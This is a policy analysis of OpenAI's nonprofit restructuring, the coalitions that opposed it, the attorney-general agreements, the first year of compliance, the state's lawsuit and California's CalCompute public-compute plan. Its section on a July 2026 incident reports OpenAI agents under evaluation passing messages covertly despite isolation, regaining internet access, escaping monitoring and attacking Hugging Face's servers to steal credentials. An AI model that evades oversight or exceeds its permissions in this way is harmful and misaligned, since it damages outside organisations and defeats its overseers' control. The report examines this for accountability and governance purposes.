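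Weissman did not think money was enough. Public Citizen also proposed an independent board of experts, paid for by OpenAI, to decide when the company had achieved AGI. Once it had, Weissman saw a strong argument for transferring the technology to the State of California. He thought OpenAI should at least license it for free to the state and federal governments, which could pass it on to users able to guarantee safety. He admitted that the idea was unorthodox. Transferring AGI to the state would keep it out of investors' hands, but it would also give a governor and a state agency the kind of power that Rose Hadshar warns officials might abuse.

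A much broader coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025. Its more than 50 member groups were led by foundations and included unions, housing organisations, racial justice campaigners, TechEquity, Oakland Privacy and the Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate had backed SB 53's public computing cluster. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) asked Bonta to sue. The petitioners wanted a court to transfer the nonprofit's assets to charities with no ties to the company, and to halt the restructuring until the state had valued those assets, including the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI's operations.

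They set a minimum of $97.4 billion, the sum that Musk and other investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets two months earlier. The San Francisco Foundation's press release, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, gave the figure as "up to $300 billion". Investors valued the whole company at roughly that much, including the part their own money had paid for, so the figure is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate of what the charity owned. Fred Blackwell, who runs the foundation, told KQED, "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit." He wanted a proper accounting and, at the end, an independent charity.

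The petition describes what looks like a bad bargain for the nonprofit. Under the reported terms of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, Microsoft would take up to 75% of profits until it recovered its money, then 49%, with 2% going to the nonprofit, until Microsoft reached a cap of $92 billion. A simple estimate of the nonprofit's future income might therefore have produced a low price. But its real wealth lay in its control of OpenAI and its claim on any profits left after every investor reached its cap. Those profits could be nothing or, if OpenAI built AGI, an enormous sum.

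### "No sale price can compensate"

Two weeks after the petition, more than 30 people signed Not for Private Gain, a letter asking both attorneys general to stop the conversion whatever the price. Its main authors were Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee; Sunny Gandhi of Encode; and Tyler Whitmer, who runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The signers included Daniel Kokotajlo and eight other former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

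Margaret Mitchell signed too, as did Stuart Russell. Two years earlier, Russell had signed the pause letter, and Mitchell and other researchers had criticized it for neglecting people whom AI was already hurting. Both could demand that OpenAI keep its promise to the public without saying whether AI's current harms or its future risks were worse.

The signatories argued that a fair price was irrelevant, because the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone, and no sum could replace the influence it already had. They compared the sale to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also warned Bonta and Jennings that the two attorneys general would themselves lose power. The attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public, but once a PBC ran the business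 on its own, the people best placed to sue its directors would be shareholders who wanted higher returns.

Selling the nonprofit's control of OpenAI could satisfy EyesOnOpenAI but would defeat the aim of Not for Private Gain. If OpenAI had paid $100 billion to a new foundation with a fully independent board, EyesOnOpenAI would have won nearly everything in its petition, but investors would have taken charge of AGI, which Hedley and his co-authors opposed. If Bonta had instead required OpenAI to keep its old structure, the nonprofit would have kept control, but the assets would have stayed with the board that had backed down in 2023, which EyesOnOpenAI considered incapable of protecting them.

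| | Public Citizen | EyesOnOpenAI | Not for Private Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main members | National consumer group | California foundations, unions and community groups | Former OpenAI staff, AI researchers, law professors and economists |
| View of the nonprofit board | A rubber stamp, to dissolve | Unable to protect the charity's assets | Weak, but worth repairing |
| What should happen to the money | New independent charities receive it | New or existing independent charities receive it | Profits above the cap benefit humanity, as before |
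| Who should control the technology | In 2024, a PBC with public rights over AGI; in 2025, new charities | Open to a for-profit company, if it pays full value | The existing nonprofit, with a stronger board |

The disagreement depends heavily on how much the nonprofit's control was worth to the public. If a board that tries to dismiss the chief executive will always lose, its control protects nobody and $100 billion is an excellent price for it. Selling it is reckless, however, if better directors could make the control effective. *Not for Private Gain* took the second view. It asked the attorneys general to remove directors who had undermined the decision on the restructuring, and to give the board its own staff, budget and regular information about the company.

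Lovely raised an objection to their claim about price in an earlier article for Obsolete. OpenAI is only one company, and if it slows down for safety, others can overtake it. An independent charity with $150 billion and a mission to campaign for binding limits on advanced AI might therefore do more for humanity than it could by controlling one laboratory. This is a strong argument if the charity would spend its money that way, but OpenAI was proposing that it fund health care, education and science.

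The petitions also overlap more than these demands suggest. EyesOnOpenAI complained at length about the loss of nonprofit control and wanted any successor charity to pursue safe and beneficial AI. Tech Oversight's national group signed Not for Private Gain and its Californian group signed EyesOnOpenAI's petition, perhaps because both documents asked Bonta to stop the deal first. Funding also linked the campaigns. The head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, signed EyesOnOpenAI's petition, and the network funded Encode, according to a disclosure by Lovely, who held a post at the network.

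### OpenAI gives way, up to a point

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Lawfare reports that the company credited conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general for the decision. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

They told Bonta that the petitioners were attacking a plan that did not exist. The nonprofit was not converting into anything, they wrote, and it alone would appoint the new PBC's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. They argued that the Blue Cross precedent did not apply, because there was no conversion and because the cases relied on statutes written for health providers. Without a conversion, they said, Musk's $97.4 billion offer was irrelevant, and it was a sham in any case. They cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit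 foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, as evidence that a charity could properly control a business. Lovely points out that the petitioners had described OpenAI's plan accurately when they wrote, and that OpenAI had since changed it.

OpenAI's main defence was that it had to raise enough money to keep up with its competitors. Its GPT-3 model, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier, and Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025. If OpenAI could not raise comparable sums, its lawyers argued, a few powerful people and companies without a charitable mission would end up controlling AGI. The lawyers were using the critics' own fear of concentrated power as a reason to let OpenAI grow. The evidence that the old structure kept OpenAI short of money is mixed. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors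 had declined to take part in recent rounds, but press reports had described one of those rounds as oversubscribed. Luigi Zingales, an economist who signed Not for Private Gain, doubted that capping returns at 100 times the money invested put off many investors.

*Not for Private Gain* welcomed the nonprofit's right to dismiss directors but said it was not enough. The old company agreement required managers to put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit in their daily decisions. Under the new plan, the nonprofit could replace a PBC director who put profit first, but directors would have a legal duty to consider profit. The paper found that five of the six safeguards it examined were still at risk and that the plan would remove the sixth, the cap on profits. SoftBank's finance chief, whose company was backing OpenAI, took a similar view of the announcement, telling investors that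 "nothing has really changed".

EyesOnOpenAI also kept up its opposition. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the group's members met Bonta in May and followed up with an urgent letter, citing OpenAI's renegotiation of its deals with Microsoft and other investors as evidence that the company still put profit first.

Public Citizen objected to the revised plan even more than to the original. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control the company and hold a stake in it worth $100 billion. The next day, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject this "categorically". Weissman feared that OpenAI would answer to almost nobody except a captive nonprofit, without even the outside shareholders who can discipline a listed company. He wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its shares and controlling interest given to new charities that would pursue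 the original mission.

This directly conflicted with Not for Private Gain, which called for that nonprofit to be strengthened. But Weissman was no longer proposing to sell control to investors, so both sides now agreed that a charity should control OpenAI and disagreed about which one. His plan would have replaced directors he considered captured, but it would also have put a company building very powerful technology under new organisations with no experience of it.

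He also thought $100 billion might be too little. OpenAI's estimated value had risen from $86 billion to $500 billion in less than two years, and he attributed much of the increase to investors' expectation that the profit cap would be removed. By his reasoning, the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between the company's value with the cap and without it.

### The OpenAI Files

The most direct cooperation between safety and anti-monopoly campaigners came in June 2025, when the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published "The OpenAI Files", a website that collects evidence about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. Fortune (2025) reports that the groups called it the most comprehensive collection of documented concerns about the company to date and wanted reforms to ensure ethical leadership and public accountability.

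Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes OpenAI as growing from an idealistic nonprofit into "an unaccountable Big Tech giant". The release follows this anti-monopoly complaint with a safety one, that a restructured company would have weaker legal duties and put millions of Americans at risk. The partners did not have to choose between demanding a fair price and demanding continued control, because a dossier on Altman's record supported either demand. The dossier mostly gathered existing reporting and documents, so it was useful to journalists and officials but could not compel answers as the attorneys general could.

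### Allies with interests of their own

Musk was the opponents' most awkward ally. He had given OpenAI about $44 million, and in February 2024 he sued, alleging that it had betrayed its founding agreement. But in 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself, by acquiring a majority stake or merging it into Tesla, and by 2024 he owned a rival, xAI. In April 2025, Bonta's office refused his request to sue in California's name, noting his personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets.

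Meta, another rival, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 asking him to block the conversion. It argued that startups would copy OpenAI by collecting tax-deductible donations as nonprofits and turning commercial once they had something to sell. EyesOnOpenAI's petition makes nearly the same point. Meta's interest in slowing a competitor is a good reason to check its argument, though the argument may still be right.

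The critics differed in how they dealt with Elon Musk, who was also trying to stop the conversion. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to act separately from his lawsuit. It stated that no signatory worked for a competitor of OpenAI and that the group had received no money from one, including Musk. Hinton said he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk". Others saw the lawsuit as useful. Encode filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an order to stop the conversion. Twelve former employees, five of whom also signed Not for Private Gain, asked to file their own brief. EyesOnOpenAI stayed out of the lawsuit but used Musk's bid as its minimum price, which let OpenAI's lawyers describe the coalition's demand as based on a competitor's stunt. The lawyers mentioned Musk almost twenty times in their reply to a petition he had not signed.

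Musk's case did not settle the question the critics cared about. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to halt the restructuring in March 2025 but allowed some of his claims to go to trial. Shortly before the trial opened in late April 2026, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman from the board. The judge ruled that existential risk, the danger safety advocates fear most, was outside the trial's scope, so Russell, whom Musk had called as a witness, could not testify about it. Under cross-examination, Musk said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, which did not help his claim to be acting for humanity.

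On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had passed. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. The verdict also supported the choice of critics who had focused on the attorneys general, since the lawsuit, brought by a rival, was decided on when he filed it.

### Subpoenas to the critics

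OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from critics of the conversion. One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena. Calvin said OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had three full-time staff at the time and was campaigning for SB 53.

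At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, including Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Whitmer's legal group and the Future of Life Institute. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. He said that Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that several organisations had begun campaigning against the restructuring soon after he sued. Encode had supported Musk in court, and OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for the opposition and whether the groups were coordinating with him. Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation, and that it is also normal for deputies to deliver them.

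His explanation is reasonable for some of the subpoena recipients. Encode had filed a brief in the case, and the Future of Life Institute had received large donations from Musk's foundation. It is weaker for the San Francisco Foundation, which had asked Bonta for a remedy of its own. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI demanded a campaigner's messages to legislators, which it didn't need to find out about Musk's money. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. Weissman, whose group received no subpoena, said the purpose was to intimidate. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

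Calvin made his account public on 10 October 2025. On 28 October, Bonta and Jennings let a revised restructuring go ahead, with the nonprofit in formal control and holding about a quarter of the shares. EyesOnOpenAI has since grown to more than 60 groups, according to the Economic Security Project, and is asking Bonta to reopen the agreement. His office said it is still investigating OpenAI, according to a 2026 commentary in Fortune.

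## What did the agreement with the attorneys general preserve, and has it worked?

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object to OpenAI's new structure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum in which he agreed not to object, relying on commitments from OpenAI. Neither formally approved the structure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in the agreements. Investors received ordinary shares with uncapped returns in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept some of its old powers over the business.

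Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the commitments last until both sides agree in writing to end them, and San Francisco's Superior Court settles disputes. The memorandum sets no fines, so if OpenAI broke a commitment, Bonta would have to ask a judge to enforce it.

### Who appoints the directors

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of stock called Class N shares. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell the company, issue more Class N shares, or take most steps that would create new shares with a vote on directors. These rights do not depend on how much of the PBC the Foundation owns.

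Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. The greater risk is probably that the Foundation gives up control itself. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, which must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. Bonta could use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but he cannot veto the change.

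The arrangement therefore depends on how independent the Foundation's directors are, and in October 2025 all but one of them also sat on the PBC's board. The agreements give the Foundation a year to add a second director who serves only on its own board. They also require a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board and annual training for people who serve on both boards. The PBC's own compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, and the PBC's board decides which of its members count as independent.

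### What counts as a safety decision

On most questions the PBC's directors may weigh profit against the mission, like the directors of any PBC. But on safety and security, the certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A director who votes to delay a lucrative model because it is dangerous does not have to justify the cost to investors. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession.

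The Foundation's board also kept its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the SSC can require safeguards or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee oversees model development as well as release. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a PBC director, but he can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive. The Foundation can also require the PBC to supply staff and technology free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

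The agreements are vague about the limits of "safety and security." The term includes whatever the SSC decides, but OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that details the SSC's powers. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. It also regrets that the mission-only duty does not explicitly cover lobbying.

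For anyone worried about an extreme concentration of power, this vagueness is the agreements' most serious weakness. A model can pass every safety test and still help a government or a company's leaders dominate everyone else. Unless the directors treat selling such a model as a safety decision, they are allowed to weigh the revenue.

### What the public gave up

Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement compares the outcome with both the old structure and OpenAI's first plan. The main differences are these:

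| | Old structure, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of directors; approval of safety decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |
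| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, by press reports | About 9% to 19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a warrant for more |
| Profits above investors' caps | All go to the nonprofit | No caps | No caps |

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. Microsoft held 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and employees and other investors owned the rest, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% while its value rose to about $190 billion.

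Whether the Foundation gained from swapping the profit cap for a larger stake depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, purely for illustration, the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI had $500 billion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received about $10 billion under the old rules, and would receive about $112 billion with its present stake. If OpenAI had $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received more than $9 trillion under the old rules, against about $2.2 trillion now, before counting the warrant. The cap protected the public in the case that critics of concentrated power fear most, where one company captures a large part of the world's wealth.

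Investors had made OpenAI's profit cap hard to keep. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless it became a company without profit caps, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

The warrant is meant to make up some of the loss. It gives the Foundation an undisclosed number of extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation, and therefore the SSC, a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

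### The first year of nonprofit oversight

When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some has since come out. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the SSC had formally requested the delay of a model twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back.

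This is the best sign that the committee has real power, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the restructuring, so one or both delays may predate the agreements.

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as its second director with no seat on the PBC's board. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which might mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware requires only that two directors serve the Foundation alone, and OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

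The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that are OpenAI customers.

The Foundation also seems to have nobody working full time on oversight. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of them support the SSC, whose members are part-time directors. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC "ensures safety". The Foundation's board has the right to demand staff from the PBC, so if the SSC has none, either the board has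 chosen not to ask or the PBC has broken its promise to provide them.

The OpenAI Foundation's grantmaking is modest for the size of its endowment. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the Foundation promised in March to give away $1 billion within a year, as part of a $25 billion commitment with no deadline. A private foundation with $190 billion would generally have to pay out about $9.5 billion a year, though that rule does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, and shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell than listed ones. Still, the coalition that wanted the charity's money in independent hands can fairly say that little of it has reached recipients.

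### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack was the hardest test of the agreements so far. Not For Private Gain's report reconstructs the weeks before it from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- **From 12 May:** AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. Staff noticed but did not understand its significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
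- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it and in doing so wiped the message board.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the evaluations. The agents soon found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet.
- **The following weekend:** About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

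The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it admitted that the software "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Anthropic and Meta also lost control of tests in which their models reached other organisations' systems, but Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to a contractor's configuration errors. OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw in the company's own defences, and coordinated on a scale that neither of the other cases involved.

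The SSC's known interventions all concerned releases, and these models were still under test. Its mandate covers development, so it could presumably have required safeguards in the test environment or asked for the evaluations to stop. But Kolter receives the same information as the PBC's directors, and if managers saw no need to stop on 27 June, they may also have seen no need to tell the directors. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but not whether the SSC knew about the earlier escapes.

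Not For Private Gain rates the duty to weigh only the mission as "potentially noncompliant" because of this incident, which is about as far as the evidence goes. Carelessness does not breach the duty, but directors would have breached it if they let the tests continue because stopping would have cost money. Proving that would require meeting minutes, emails or testimony, none of which the public has.

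### Two verdicts on compliance

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report, by lawyers at Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reviews the agreements term by term. It rates five of the 20 commitments as met and presumes that OpenAI has met eight more, mostly because nothing public suggests otherwise. It rates three as potentially breached: the mission-only duty, the supply of staff and resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the PBC's board. It rates the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

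The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, is much harsher. Indirect evidence suggests that it comes from EyesOnOpenAI. The *Report Card* mentions a letter its publishers sent to Bonta in May 2026, and the Economic Security Project says EyesOnOpenAI asked him to revisit the agreement that month. Both the *Report Card* and an EyesOnOpenAI letter reported by ArcaMax accuse OpenAI of self-dealing with Cerebras, a chip company.

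The *Report Card*'s strongest evidence concerns financial interests. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Such deals can be fair to the company, but they are a good reason to want directors without these interests. The memorandum lets the PBC's board judge for itself whether its members have such interests.

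The *Report Card* is less fair on two other points. It describes Christiano's appointment as a last-minute step, but the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and gave the Foundation a director with the safety expertise that Not For Private Gain had called for in November 2025. It also says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. The word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement on a tax form, but that form covers 2024, and the memorandum defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI said the underlying goal had not changed.

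Both documents say that the boards overlap too much and that the SSC probably lacks staff, but they differ on whether the structure can be made to work. Not For Private Gain asks for more people and disclosure, while the *Report Card* argues that it "was never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), promised more isolated test environments and much more spending on ways to intervene when models misbehave. In September it published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and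 Transluce) would examine the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment from the inside. Outside assessors may do more to catch the next escape than a committee of part-time directors. But they work under protocols that OpenAI published, and the restructuring agreements do not oblige it to keep them.

The memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress toward the mission "at least annually", which could have answered questions about the SSC. No report had appeared by early September 2026, and there has been no public sign of one since, although the restructuring's first anniversary passed on 28 October. The memorandum gives no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year. Without the report, outsiders must rely on court testimony and leaks to learn how the Foundation uses its powers.

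### California sues the company and the charity

When Bonta accepted the restructuring, he said his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A little over a year later, he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack.

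The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and claims under the Unfair Competition Law that the company let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

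The nuisance claim is the less conventional one. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a similar claim against companies that had promoted lead paint, but lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas much of what California fears from OpenAI's tests has not happened yet.

Bonta wants the defendants to adopt safer practices, surrender profits, and each pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has admitted counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. But courts can count violations in other ways. In a 2022 case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh, an appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million by counting deceptive marketing materials individually. A court order governing how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to the company than any fine.

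The opening pages of the California Department of Justice's complaint call the Foundation and the PBC together "OpenAI" and do not separate what each did. The most likely reason for suing the Foundation is that it appoints the PBC's directors and houses the committee that oversees safety (the SSC). Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed in a private suit over ChatGPT's effect on one user, also names the nonprofit as the parent that governs the organisation. An order that binds the Foundation could also reach the SSC, but any penalty on the Foundation would come out of charitable assets that Bonta has a duty to protect.

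Bonta does not appear to base the case on the memorandum. The complaint's caption cites only the two statutes, and its introduction does not mention the agreement. That is understandable, since the memorandum carries no penalties and enforcing it would require evidence of what the directors were thinking. The memorandum also preserves each side's rights in other litigation, so he can sue under ordinary law without giving up the agreement. Still, the state accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". If it proves that the directors made safety decisions with those priorities, it will have most of what it needs to show that they broke the mission-only duty.

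The case is still undecided. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

### What a public share offering would change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain's report. Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would still appoint every director through its Class N shares, however small its stake became, and the PBC would need its consent to weaken those shares' rights.

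New shares would dilute the Foundation's protection against other shareholders who want to remove a director. If every common share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, the other shareholders needed about 90% of their combined votes to succeed when the Foundation held 26% of the shares. At 22.3% they need about 86%, and at 15% they would need about 78%. These thresholds are still high, and the Foundation would appoint the replacement, so dilution alone is unlikely to end its control.

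Critics worry more about the pressure on the directors. Once the shares trade daily, a decision by the SSC to halt a major model could cut the company's value by billions of dollars within hours. A 1% fall would cost the Foundation $1.9 billion of its $190 billion stake, nearly twice what it has promised to give away in a year. The mission-only duty forbids directors to consider investors' losses in such a decision, but they would still know about those losses.

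An IPO would also require OpenAI, under American securities law, to describe its governance, its important contracts and its dealings with its executives. These disclosures could reveal the terms of the warrant and perhaps those of the SSC's approval right. Weissman had complained that OpenAI would lack the outside shareholders who discipline a listed company. An IPO would bring in such shareholders, although they would mostly want higher returns.

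Teri Olle of Economic Security California argues that Bonta should revisit the agreement before the IPO. An IPO that does not change the Class N rights may not trigger the 21-day notice, so he might have to raise the issue himself at the quarterly meetings that OpenAI's executives must offer him. He would have more influence before the IPO than after it, when any change to the structure would also affect members of the public who had bought shares relying on it.

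## Would public compute change who can build and test AI?

The restructuring agreements try to govern a company that already has vast computing power. Public compute would give computing power to people outside such companies, who have very little. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis of SB 53 quoted a Washington Post article reporting that Stanford University's natural language research group had 68 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations) for all its work, while Meta was planning to acquire 350,000. Companies produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academics produced three, although as late as 2014 most breakthroughs had come from universities.

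### Vouchers, clusters and public models

A government can pay for computing in three ways, which differ in what the public owns at the end.

The quickest way to provide public compute is to hand out vouchers, which are credits that researchers spend with private cloud companies. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relays a Politico story, likens the credits to a prepaid subscription that can't be exchanged for cash. It reports that National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from several providers, planned to donate $100 million in credits to the Genesis Mission, the White House's programme to speed up science with AI. With vouchers, nobody has to build anything, and a project can rent thousands of chips for a month and then stop. Researchers keep their results when the credits run out, but they own no machines.

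A publicly owned cluster takes longer to set up because a state or university must buy the chips, house them, hire staff to run them and decide who may use them. The chips age quickly, so the owner has to keep finding money to replace them.

A full public option would also build models. The closest example is probably Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, along with the code and documentation needed to reproduce it. In the United States, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for a public option in AI and for rules requiring dominant cloud companies to serve all customers on fair terms.

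CalCompute, the cluster in SB 53, would be publicly owned. The text of the law, which CounselStack reproduces, calls for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and train its users. The text does not mention building models.

### What each group wants from it

Anti-monopoly advocates want an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a group of University of California students, alumni and faculty, says in *What Is CalCompute?* that the three together hold two-thirds of the world's cloud market. It adds that Microsoft gave OpenAI preferential access to computing power and Amazon did the same for Anthropic, so a startup's survival may depend on the goodwill of a company that backs its rival. Writing in CalMatters (2025), Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project called computing power "the highway system of the AI revolution".

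In theory, a public option also helps people who never use it, because private sellers have to match its price. A public cloud with 1,000 chips can support a few hundred research teams, though it is too small to make Amazon lower its prices. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) expresses the hope that public compute will reduce concentration in cloud computing, but that would take a far larger cluster than any American state has built.

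AI safety advocates mainly want public compute for independent research and testing. Wiener told the Senate committee in 2025 that CalCompute would do research on the safe and secure deployment of large models. The stated aims of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the main federal programme, include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), security and trust. Researchers with their own chips could also run more reliable experiments. Chris Lupo, who directs the school of applied computing at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, said in CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) that academics who run a model on campus need not worry that a company will change it halfway through an experiment.

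AI ethics advocates have reason to care about uses that no company would fund, and about who holds the data. Craig Hayward, who advises California's community colleges on AI, told CalMatters he fears that student data will leak even though Cal State's contract bars OpenAI from training on it. He also said that colleges running their own systems could track how much electricity and water they use, the kind of information that OpenAI withheld from Stanford's transparency index.

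Some ethics objections to commercial AI would remain even if the state owned the computers. About 4,000 people have signed a San Francisco State professor's petition to end Cal State's contract with OpenAI. The petition objects that ChatGPT "is indifferent to whether its answers are correct", which could be equally true of a chatbot run on a public cluster.

### CalCompute has a plan for a plan

SB 53 assigns a consortium of 14 unpaid members inside the state's Government Operations Agency to design CalCompute. The agency's secretary appoints eight of them, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The speaker of the Assembly appoints three from trade unions, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Cloud companies and AI developers have no reserved seats, though a technical expert could work for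 one.

By 1 January 2027 the agency must send the legislature the consortium's report, which has to cover:

- the computing infrastructure that California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and who might pay
- how to govern it, and how to choose its users and projects
- its effects on workers, including how to make use of existing public employees
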